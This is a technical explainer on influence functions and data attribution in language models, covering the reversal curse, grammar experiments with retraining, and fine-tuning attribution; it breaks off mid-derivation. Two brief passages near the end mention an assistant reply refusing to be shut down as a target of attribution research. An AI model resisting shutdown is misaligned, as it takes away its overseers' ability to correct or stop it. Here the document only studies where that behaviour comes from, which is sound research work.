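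Kou and colleagues also scored individual sentences by removing them from an example and recalculating its influence. Passages devoted to finding another approach after a solution has reached the right answer had a positive influence on both mathematics and code, although other researchers had regarded them as wasteful overthinking. When Kou and colleagues removed these passages from the training data and fine-tuned again, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. This tests the passages' effect directly, but removing them also left the model with less text to learn from.

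*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting pretraining with abstract data generated by simple algorithms improves later training on language, code and mathematics. The abstract data contain no facts or worked answers, so the improvement cannot come from memorising them. "Procedural" here describes how the data are generated, whereas Ruis and colleagues use it for documents that demonstrate a method.

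## Tests with invented training sentences

The texts found in a scan differ in subject, length, wording and style, so it is hard to tell which feature gave a text its score. Researchers can control these features by writing the training sentences themselves. The influence formula needs only a text's gradient, which can be computed even if the text was never in the training data. Researchers can therefore compute a sentence's influence on a query, change one feature and compute it again. The result also does not depend on which texts a scan sampled.

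Grosse and colleagues tested invented sentences after noticing a pattern in their scans. For the query about the first US president, the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before George Washington. In the larger models, the office still came first even though the phrasing varied considerably.

### Two invented facts

To test whether the order mattered, the researchers invented two facts that no model could have learned already: the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and a substance called gleem consists of hydrogenium and oxium. Each query used the first part of a fact as the prompt and the name or ingredients as the completion. They then scored six groups of training sentences.

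| Training sentence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the name still after the rest of the fact | Stays high |
| Name removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Reduced |
| Unrelated to the fact | Near zero |
| Name moved before the rest of the fact | Much reduced |
| Name first, rest of the fact removed | About the same as with the fact included |

The first four groups suggest that the scores depend on what a sentence states. Paraphrasing a sentence preserved its influence, but a sentence on the right subject that left out the name had almost none.

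The reversed sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", states the same fact but scored much lower. In the last group, removing the presidency from this sentence left its score essentially unchanged, so its remaining influence came from the name alone and not from weak learning of the fact. Training on an unusual name makes the model more likely to produce that name in any context.

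The arithmetic behind this comparison is simple. A text's loss is a sum over its tokens, so the score of the reversed sentence has two parts:

$$\text{score}=\text{score}(\text{name})+\text{score}(\text{rest of the fact, given the name})$$

The model reads from left to right, so the words after a name at the start of a sentence cannot affect its prediction of that name. The first part is therefore the same with or without the presidency. Removing the presidency barely changes the total, so the second part, which is the only one that connects the name with the office, must be close to zero.

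Grosse and colleagues found a similar effect in translation. Their query was an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by a Mandarin version. The 100 most influential texts mostly had English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. One of these, slightly modified, scored 0.116 for the 52-billion-parameter model. The score fell to 0.030 when the Mandarin came before the English, and to 0.020 when the Mandarin appeared alone.

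The researchers say that reversing the order usually lowers the score at least tenfold, but in this example it falls only about fourfold. After subtracting the score for the Mandarin alone, the original order scores 0.096 and the reverse 0.010, a nearly tenfold difference. This test is harder to interpret than the one with invented facts because the researchers started from texts with very high scores, which almost any change is likely to lower.

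### Reading and predicting in different layers

Grosse and colleagues propose that the order matters because a Transformer's lower layers represent the text so far, while its upper layers work out the details of the next words. If a training sentence begins with "George Washington", the lower layers represent Washington and the upper layers predict the office. The query reverses the order, so the lower layers must represent the office and the upper layers must predict Washington. The layers do not share weights, so changing how the lower layers represent Washington does not directly change how the upper layers predict him.

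A toy model with two people, Alice and Bob, makes this precise. Each person has a reading weight $r$ and a predicting weight $p$, and the model's tendency to predict Bob after reading about Alice is

$$r_{\text{Alice}}\;p_{\text{Bob}}$$

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" changes only these two weights. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on $r_{\text{Bob}}\,p_{\text{Alice}}$, which contains neither of them, so the two gradients share no parameters. Their product is therefore zero, and the training sentence has no influence on the reversed question.

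The approximation may exaggerate this separation because EK-FAC treats layers as independent. Its curvature correction therefore cannot carry an update from the lower layers to the upper ones, whereas an exact correction might. This makes evidence from actual training especially valuable.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested a similar explanation by training small Transformers on pairs of inverse relations. The training data included both directions of the facts about one set of entities, but only one direction of each fact about another set. When each entity had its own learned vector instead of a written name, the networks inferred the missing directions well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975. When the entities had two-token names, ordinary networks got 0.0% of the missing directions right, whatever their depth.

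Wang and Sun then trained networks to predict the lower layers' internal representation of an entity instead of its name. This links reading to predicting, and the networks began to answer reversed questions, which supports the layer explanation. However, accuracy fell in deeper networks and when more entities shared part of a name. Wang and Sun attribute this to interference between updates for similar names, which suggests a second cause of the failure on reversed questions. Their solution also depended on knowing in advance where in the network each entity's representation would form.

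### The reversal curse

Soon after the influence study, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the same effect in *The Reversal Curse*, using a different method. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts gave the name first and 30 gave the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The table shows how often the 175-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

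| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The training data also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. This did not help, and neither did larger models, more data or different training settings.

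An influence score estimates the change in the probability of the right answer, but a small gain in that probability might not change accuracy. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training data. Like the last comparison in the Zorald Pfaff test, this separates learning a fact from becoming familiar with a name. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, and in 11 of them the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

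"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the tests with invented sentences, because the training data are unknown and pages about a celebrity's parents are probably more common than pages that start from the parent. The 33% figure also covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent.

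Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to pretrained models but relied on approximations, while Berglund and colleagues measured the effect of training directly but fine-tuned on artificial facts. Berglund and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch and found that they completely failed to generalise in reverse. Because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it unlikely that the word-order result is just an error in EK-FAC. The agreement is good evidence that the near-zero scores for reversed sentences are meaningful, but little evidence that the highest-scoring texts in a scan are the right ones.

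More data may hide the problem without solving it, since a large corpus will often contain a well-known fact in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because many facts are rare. They propose also training on each text backwards, with chosen parts such as names left intact.

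### Facts in the prompt

The failure mostly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size that Berglund and colleagues tested reversed at least 96% of the facts in their prompts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues put the whole celebrity dataset into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). So the models can reverse a statement in the prompt, but training on a statement in one direction does not teach them to recall it in the other.

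Very small models may lack even this ability. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that models of roughly GPT-2's size struggle to complete "The father of John is" after reading that the son of Michael is John. It finds a trend towards correct answers in the larger Mistral-7B.

In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the fine-tuned Gemini model scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. It always preferred names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence. The model may therefore have known the reversed fact but been biased against the right name.

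Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, addressed this by also training Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce every name without a description. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed on the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each. Training the model to reason before answering helped, but the model still did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt. Asked about a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled one name after another and checked each person's description. These checks go from name to description, as in training, so a correct answer from a reasoning model does not show that it has stored the reversed fact.

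Retrieving the original text is another way round the problem. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) found that models used facts more flexibly when a retrieval system placed the relevant training text in the prompt. The system was idealised, because it always included a relevant text.

### When training does produce both directions

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a reversal is valid only if the relation changes too. "Parent" must become "child", for example, and "every eagle is a bird" does not imply that every bird is an eagle. A model can also appear to reverse a fact by drawing on other training sentences. Lampinen and colleagues found some above-chance generalisation from fine-tuning when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might infer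 that eagles are birds from other sentences that mention eagles' wings.

Changing what the model has to predict has a larger effect. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared next-token training with methods that hide part of a sentence and train the model to restore it. Next-token training failed on the held-out reversals even when most other facts appeared in both directions. On the celebrity facts, BERT reached 86% by filling in hidden words, and Google's Gemma 3 reached 45% when it had to write out the full version of a partly hidden sentence.

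Both figures fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The models had to be trained to predict that name from the rest of the fact. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately, since their internal representations of a fact and its reverse were no closer than those of some other pairs of facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for simple linear links between the two representations, so a more complicated connection is possible.

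Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, are a partial exception. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concludes that this training weakens the asymmetry but does not eliminate reversal failures. *DiffER* (2026) reports that one such model still failed badly on direct reversals.

Grosse and colleagues warned that their tests concern influence functions, not full training, and that models might learn to generalise across word orders through nonlinear processes that the scores miss. An experiment in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this could happen with ordinary next-token training. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented marriages. When trained only on statements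 like "Alice's husband is Bob", the model answered almost no reversed questions correctly. It answered about half correctly when they added statements equating a person with themselves, such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob".

The toy model shows why such uninformative sentences might help. Suppose that training on the marriage has set $r_{\text{Alice}}$ and $p_{\text{Bob}}$ to 1, while $r_{\text{Bob}}$ and $p_{\text{Alice}}$ are still 0. A small step on "Alice is Alice" raises $p_{\text{Alice}}$ to $\eta$, and a small step on "Bob is Bob" raises $r_{\text{Bob}}$ to $\eta$. The tendency to predict Alice after reading about Bob is then

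$$r_{\text{Bob}}\;p_{\text{Alice}}=\eta^2$$

Either sentence alone would leave this product at zero, so a first-order score would give neither sentence any influence on the reversed question, as in the two-weight network described earlier. Ma and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer Transformer, assuming the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites.

The effect was fragile in the real model. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. When Ma and colleagues used the simpler sentence "the name of Alice is Alice" instead of the one about her husband's wife, the model never learned the reversed facts.

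## Removing influential data and retraining

Sentences such as "the name of Bob is Bob" helped a model learn reversed facts, although a first-order score would not have shown that they helped. A text can also score highly even though it made no difference to training. The strongest check on a claim about generalisation is to delete a group of texts, retrain the model from scratch and test whether it gets worse.

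Retraining repeats every stage of learning, so the result includes early effects that a score computed on the finished model can miss. Deleting a whole group also reveals the effect of texts that can substitute for one another. Most importantly, researchers can choose a group in which no text contains what the model is supposed to have learned. If the model then does worse at it, and deleting an equally large group of other texts does little harm, the model was generalising from the deleted texts rather than copying from them.

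The obstacle to retraining is the amount of computing it takes. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of grammar published in October 2026, Dai, Zhou and colleagues retrained 270 models. Each had only 67 million parameters, but training them and the five original models took about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Calculating the influence scores took 190 hours on less powerful GPUs. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 another 270 times, at $2.75 million a run, would cost more than $700 million.

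Influence scores can now be computed for much larger models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters, but used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, to compare scores with the results of retraining.

### Fifteen grammatical constructions

Language models can learn constructions that are rare or absent in their training data. Patil and colleagues showed this in 2024 by removing the sentences that contained a construction and training models on the rest, which usually reduced performance on the construction only modestly. The models must have learned it from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that support a construction without containing it. Sentences that contain the construction are called direct evidence.

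Oba and colleagues, also in 2024, found that indirect evidence was not always enough. They put made-up words into the training data. Their models learned from direct examples, in which the made-up word was the subject of "loves herself", but failed to generalise when other words came between the two. In experiments like this, researchers have to guess beforehand which sentences might help. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to search for them instead.

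The experiment used five models trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting parameters. The tests came from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. Each pair contains two slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes a test if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Passing or failing does not vary smoothly with the parameters, so Dai and colleagues needed another quantity for the influence calculation. For a grammatical sentence $x^+$ and an ungrammatical one $x^-$, they used

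$$m=\log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-),\qquad \ell_{\text{pair}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The margin $m$ is positive if the model prefers the right sentence. The gradient of this loss weights each pair by $1/(1+e^{m})$. A pair that the model gets right by 3 nats has a weight of 0.05, and one it gets wrong by 3 nats has a weight of 0.95, so the scores mostly reflect pairs where the model does not yet strongly prefer the right sentence.

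For each of 15 constructions, Dai and colleagues averaged this loss over several hundred pairs and ranked every training sentence with EK-FAC. They used hand-written rules to exclude direct evidence, then removed the 60,000 highest-ranking sentences that were left, about 2.5% of the corpus. The new models started from the same parameters as the originals and saw the remaining sentences in the same order. The researchers tested these models on minimal pairs they had not used for the ranking.

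They also trained models without three other groups of 60,000 sentences. The first was a random group with matching sentence lengths and word frequencies. The second contained the sentences that shared the most words with the pairs used for the ranking, as measured by BM25. The third was a random sample of direct evidence, which they could draw for only five constructions because the corpus had too few such sentences for the others. The table gives the percentage of pairs the models got right for eight of the constructions, averaged over the five starting points.

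| Construction | Nothing removed | Random | Influential | BM25 | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This sketch / *this sketches | 94.1 | 94.2 | 85.6 | 94.2 | – |
| The woman cleans / *the women cleans | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't / *don't appear | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / *suffers | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 78.2 | 69.1 |
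| Insulted by Tina / *smiled by Tina | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| More than / *at least, after "no man has revealed" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 74.3 | 71.3 |
| Only / *even Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 82.4 | – |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / *who criticized Karen | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 58.7 | – |

Removing the influential sentences did more harm than removing random ones for all 15 constructions and all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 did much less harm, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result.

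The influential sentences were also specific to their construction. Removing a construction's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those of another construction lowered it by 0.3. The effect on other constructions averaged 2.2 points within the same grammatical category and 0.4 points across categories. For example, agreement in "this sketch" and in "these gray books" differs only by the adjective before the noun, and removing the influential sentences for either one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

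Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their high scores and the direct ones at random, and they left between 13% and 87% of the direct evidence in place. Comparing the two removals therefore doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more. Removing the 60,000 most influential direct sentences would have been a fairer comparison.

Some of the largest losses are hard to interpret. A model that knew nothing about a construction and had no other bias would get about half the pairs right, but accuracy on the Karen sentences fell to 6%, so the retrained models strongly preferred the wrong sentence. BLiMP generates its pairs from templates, so the test pairs resembled the ones used for the ranking, and removing the sentences that favoured one pattern may have led the models to favour another. Dai and colleagues raise this possibility for constructions that the models had barely learned,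 which also tended to lose the most. The smaller losses on well-learned constructions, such as the fall from 94% to 86% for "this sketch", are better evidence that grammatical knowledge depended on the removed sentences.

### What the influential sentences had in common

The share of direct evidence depends heavily on how much of the ranking is counted. For sentences with "there" and a quantifier, such as "there aren't many lights", direct evidence made up 90% of the top 100 sentences but only 15% of the top 60,000. Across the 15 constructions, the median share in the top 60,000 was 5.7%. These shares are low partly because the corpus had fewer than 60,000 direct examples for ten of the constructions. A reader who looked only at the top of the ranking for "there" would conclude that the model had learned from examples of the construction itself, and would miss many other sentences that also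 mattered.

Dai and colleagues broke each filter into its conditions to find out what those other sentences had in common with the construction. For example, one pair consists of "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence ending in "itself". A direct example needs a reflexive pronoun, a subject for its verb and a relative clause inside that subject. The influential sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has the pronoun and the subject but no relative clause.

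For the 11 constructions where the measure could vary, influential sentences met these structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random group, with a range of 1.3 to 62 times. Their BM25 scores, which measure word overlap, were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as high as those of the random group. So the sentences resembled the constructions mainly in structure, even in a model with 67 million parameters. This resemblance is more abstract than one might expect from the 2023 scans, where the smallest model's top texts mostly shared words with the query. Some of the difference probably comes from the method, because averaging the loss over hundreds of pairs with different words emphasises what the pairs have in common.

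Some of the indirect evidence would ordinarily count as direct. One influential sentence for "this sketch" contains "those products", which is the same kind of agreement. The filter missed it because "products" was not on the list of nouns used in the tests. For constructions with word lists like this one, the experiment shows generalisation to new words, which is a weaker result than generalisation from one construction to another. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand to see how many direct examples the filters had missed.

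Pairs of constructions in the same grammatical category also shared more of their influential sentences (11.7% on average) than pairs in different categories (5.8%). Two random groups of sentences of the same size would share about 2.5%. Grouping the constructions by overlap reproduced three of the five categories that had more than one member, although the method used no information about categories.

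The method of calculating the curvature made little difference to which sentences ranked highest. In a trial run, Dai and colleagues calculated it with sampled next tokens and with the actual ones, and 97% of the top 60,000 sentences were the same. For two constructions, they also tried removing only the top 20,000 sentences. This caused about 60% of the loss that removing 60,000 did, so the sentences further down the list still mattered, though less.

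These tests do not show how accurate any single score is, because removing a group can do a lot of damage even if many of its sentences are irrelevant. Dai and colleagues also did not test whether the scores predict how large the loss will be.

### Removing a property and searching for it

Sindlinger and colleagues reversed this procedure in November 2026. They chose a property, such as a construction or a fact, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that had the property. For the questions that only the full-corpus model answered correctly, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

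They did this for four grammatical constructions, with GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. One was the use of polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Another was the word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" The table shows results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show what percentage of the ten highest-ranking sentences had the property.

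| Construction | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1 | 91.3 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| Polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| Word order in questions | 58.7 | 44.5 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 37.1 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

TrackStar was the best method for facts, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences named both of the things the fact connects. The figure was 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

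The grammar percentages come from samples of different sizes. Only 33 pairs qualified for polarity items and 69 for "there", compared with 354 for reflexive pronouns. The filters also made errors. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked the word-order filter by hand, only 62% of the sentences it selected were real examples, and it missed 38% of all real examples. If precision measured with such a filter is 50%, the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

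BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, better than every influence method, and did about as well as the best one on word order. In the reflexive pronoun test, the right and wrong sentences differed only in the pronoun, so BM25 was in effect searching for sentences that contained "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues counted any sentence with such a pronoun as correct, so BM25 was bound to get a perfect score.

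The definition also limits what the fall in accuracy shows. A model that has almost never seen "himself" or "herself" has no basis for choosing between them, however well it has learned that pronouns agree with nouns. Retraining without those sentences therefore shows that the model needed them to learn the words, but not that it learned agreement from them.

Facts are even harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one part, unless the name was very common. The retrained models still answered many of the questions correctly. Of the 659 facts that the Wikipedia model got right, its retrained counterpart got 398 right. It may have learned them from spellings the filter missed, or guessed from the kind of name in the question.

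The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after the removal but gained 158 new ones. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to weaker competition between answers. If Warsaw is no longer a likely answer, for example, the model may correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital. However, they trained each model only once and shuffled its data separately, so chance probably explains some of the losses and gains. Some of the 261 lost facts may therefore have had little to do with the removed sentences, which would make the influence methods look worse than they are.

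### Subtracting the score of the wrong sentence

Both studies of grammar scored the difference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, because scoring the grammatical sentence alone can point to the wrong training texts. For example, the grammatical sentence might be "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical one "The boy hurt herself". The table gives invented scores for three training sentences.

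| Training sentence | Score for "himself" | Score for "herself" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt the dog. | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| The king blamed himself. | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| She taught herself Greek. | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

The training example about the dog ranks first by its score for the correct sentence. It makes "The boy hurt" more probable, which helps both sentences equally and so does not affect the choice between them. Ranking the examples by the difference between their scores for the two sentences puts the one about the king first.

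This works because log-probabilities, and therefore influence scores, are sums over words. The first three words contribute the same amount to both scores, so they cancel:

$$\Delta(z)=\text{score}(z,\text{himself}\mid\text{The boy hurt})-\text{score}(z,\text{herself}\mid\text{The boy hurt})$$

The cancellation is only approximate in the scores that Sindlinger and colleagues used, because they scaled each sentence's gradient to unit length before subtracting.

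The subtraction made little difference to the rankings for "there", word order and facts. For reflexive pronouns and polarity items, the score of the right sentence alone was not enough to find sentences with the property. The subtraction also ties the results more closely to particular words. For reflexive pronouns, 96% of the retrieved sentences that had the property contained the same pronoun as the query, perhaps because the subtraction penalises sentences with the other pronoun.

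The 2023 scans of large models did not subtract scores in this way. For the reply in which the assistant refuses to be shut down, the obvious comparison would be a reply in the same style that consents. Texts that only made the subject or tone more probable would then lose most of their score, and texts that favoured refusal would rank higher. But two long replies differ in many ways, so the result would depend on how the researchers wrote the alternative. A minimal pair already includes the right answer and a suitable wrong one.

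### Error or indirect evidence

The two studies seem to disagree. Dai and colleagues found that influential sentences without the construction matter a great deal, while Sindlinger and colleagues found that influence functions often fail to retrieve sentences with the property. Part of the disagreement comes from how they define direct evidence. Both used the same BLiMP pairs for reflexive pronouns, but Dai and colleagues classed the sentence about ESPN's personalities as indirect evidence because it has no relative clause. Sindlinger and colleagues would have counted it as a direct example because it contains "themselves".

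Precision can also be low even if the property is essential. Removing every sentence with a reflexive pronoun could ruin the model's grasp of these words, even though adding one more such sentence would hardly change the finished model, as with the ten thousand copies of a speech. Sentences of another kind might each have more effect and so rank higher.

Many of the apparent misses seem to help the model. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the top sentences without the property contained part of it, such as a negation without a polarity item. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" shows that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns, which the model needs to know to choose "himself". Dai and colleagues found that removing partial examples does harm, which makes this interpretation more credible.

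The results for facts were mixed. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues counted the single mentions as misses, although they had removed many such sentences from the training data. They removed these sentences because Nadkarni and colleagues had found that removing only the sentences with both names did not fully suppress a fact. Single mentions can affect an answer, as the earlier tests of fact tracing also showed, but perhaps only by making Poland a more likely answer to any question about a country. The date lines and other fragments near the top are better explained as errors caused by gradient scaling.

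Retraining on the second study's corpora without the high-ranking sentences that lack the property would settle the matter for these sentences, but neither study did this. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) runs a similar test for parts of a network, such as single attention heads. It traces them to training texts and tests the result by removing texts during pretraining and by adding more of them.

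Another solution is to design the data so that indirect evidence cannot exist. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark of entirely fictitious facts, some attached to tokens added to the vocabulary. The documents that state such a fact are its only source, so any ranking that puts other documents above them is wrong. This makes the benchmark good for comparing methods, and tests on it have shown that redundant and distracting text makes attribution worse. The benchmark can't be used to find which documents support a construction in ordinary language, where the interesting cases are those whose sources nobody knows beforehand.

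Dai and colleagues point out that grammar has an advantage here over facts and reasoning. Linguists have detailed theories about which constructions are related, and researchers can use them to judge independently whether an unexpected sentence is plausible evidence. There is no comparable theory of which pages should make a model more likely to refuse to be shut down.

### From small models to large ones

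All of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Dai and colleagues suggest their method may still be valid at larger scale. They cite *Small-to-Large Generalization*, in which Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry compared how the choice of training data affects models of different sizes.

They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets, including Wikipedia articles, books, scientific papers and selections of web text. They then measured each model's loss on six tests. A dataset that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for the 760-million-parameter one, even though the small model took 1/175 as much computing to train. On some tests this was true even when the small model's answers were no better than random guesses.

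The agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of questions with factual answers, particularly for the smallest models. The small and large models agreed about most individual examples on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, but often disagreed on SQuAD. This suggests that findings about facts will transfer less reliably than findings about general language ability.

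*Small-to-Large Generalization* supports the experiments on grammar only indirectly. Replacing Wikipedia with scientific papers is a far bigger change than removing 2.5% of the sentences in a corpus. The study tested attribution scores across model sizes only in image classifiers. Scores from networks 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did, with an LDS of 0.19 compared with 0.21, though both figures are low. The study's largest language model had about 11 times as many parameters as those of Dai and colleagues, but still far fewer than 32 billion.

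Even comparisons between whole datasets can fail to transfer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 datasets by training small models on them. A slight change in the learning rate was enough to reverse the order of two versions of the same web corpus. The reason can be seen in the effect of one training step on the loss for a test set:

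$$\Delta\ell_{\text{test}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\top}H_{\text{test}}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

The first term is gradient similarity, and the second is a curvature term that penalises overshooting. Suppose dataset A has a similarity of 2 and a curvature term of 100, and dataset B has 1.5 and 20. At a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss more. At 0.02, B lowers it more, by 0.026 compared with 0.020 for A. When Wang and colleagues trained the small models with a very low learning rate, their ranking of datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with that of carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models.

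Dai and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and trained their models on every sentence at least 14 times before testing them. Large models are trained on most of their pretraining text far fewer times. A model trained many times on a small corpus might depend more on particular sentences, in which case removing sentences from a larger corpus would do less damage.

A test can also give the wrong answer if the model is too small to have learned the ability. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained on 68 million tokens, removing every sentence with a reflexive pronoun raised accuracy from 58% to 62%. At 1.3 billion tokens, the same removal lowered it from 75% to 31%. Anyone who ran only the smaller experiment would have concluded that these sentences were useless.

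Individual training examples can differ in influence between models of different sizes. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters shared 41.5% of their top-ranked training examples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones. Rankings were less similar across model families, and some examples near the bottom of the list for Google's Gemma 3 were near the top for the others. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared six sizes of Pythia model and found broadly similar changes during training. But several changes came later in the smaller models, and the subjects that dominated the most influential examples varied with size.

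We can therefore reasonably expect large models to learn grammar partly from indirect evidence too, but we cannot assume that the sentences that influence a small model will also influence a large one. Testing this directly would take far fewer than 270 retrained models. For "this sketch", removing influential sentences lowered the score by 8.6 points more than removing random ones, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across the five starting points. One pair of runs would have been enough to detect that difference. Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to study text about AI in pretraining data, so a single comparison is feasible with models about 100 times the size of those Dai and colleagues used.

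## Tracing and changing what fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning takes far less data and computation than pretraining, so researchers can delete influential examples and retrain models with billions of parameters, often several times. The influence calculation is harder to interpret, though, because a fine-tuning dataset may have only a few thousand examples, and a large model can fit them in many different ways. The fit it reaches depends on its pretrained parameters and the optimiser.

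A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the problem. Suppose there is one fine-tuning example, which the model fits whenever $a+b=2$, and that the model's answer to some other question is $a$. With the same fine-tuning data, that answer can still vary with the starting weights and the optimiser. Gradient descent changes both weights equally. If pretraining left both weights at 0, fine-tuning ends at $a=b=1$ and the answer is 1. If pretraining left them at 3 and 0, fine-tuning ends at 2.5 and −0.5 and the answer is 2.5. An optimiser that started from 0 and 0 but moved $a$ four times as fast as $b$ would give 1.6.

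The loss has a flat direction here, as in the earlier two-weight network, so the score needs damping. The damped score describes a small step away from the finished model and doesn't account for where pretraining left the weights.

### From a fine-tuned answer back to pretraining

The multi-stage scores that Bao and colleagues calculate take this dependence on pretraining into account. With the distance penalty described earlier, the fine-tuned parameters $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ minimise an objective that includes the pretrained parameters $\theta^{\text{pt}}$:

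$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$$

The gradient is zero at this minimum. If a change in the pretraining data shifts $\theta^{\text{pt}}$ by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient can stay at zero only if the fine-tuned parameters shift by

$$\alpha\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,\delta$$

where $H_{\text{ft}}$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. In a direction with curvature $h$, the share of the shift that survives fine-tuning is $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.0001$ and $h=0.0009$, a tenth survives. Where the fine-tuning loss is flat, the whole shift survives. Pretraining texts therefore affect a fine-tuned answer mainly through directions that the fine-tuning data leave unconstrained.

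The ordinary influence formula gives $\delta$ for one pretraining text. Multiplying the surviving shift by the query's gradient gives the multi-stage score:

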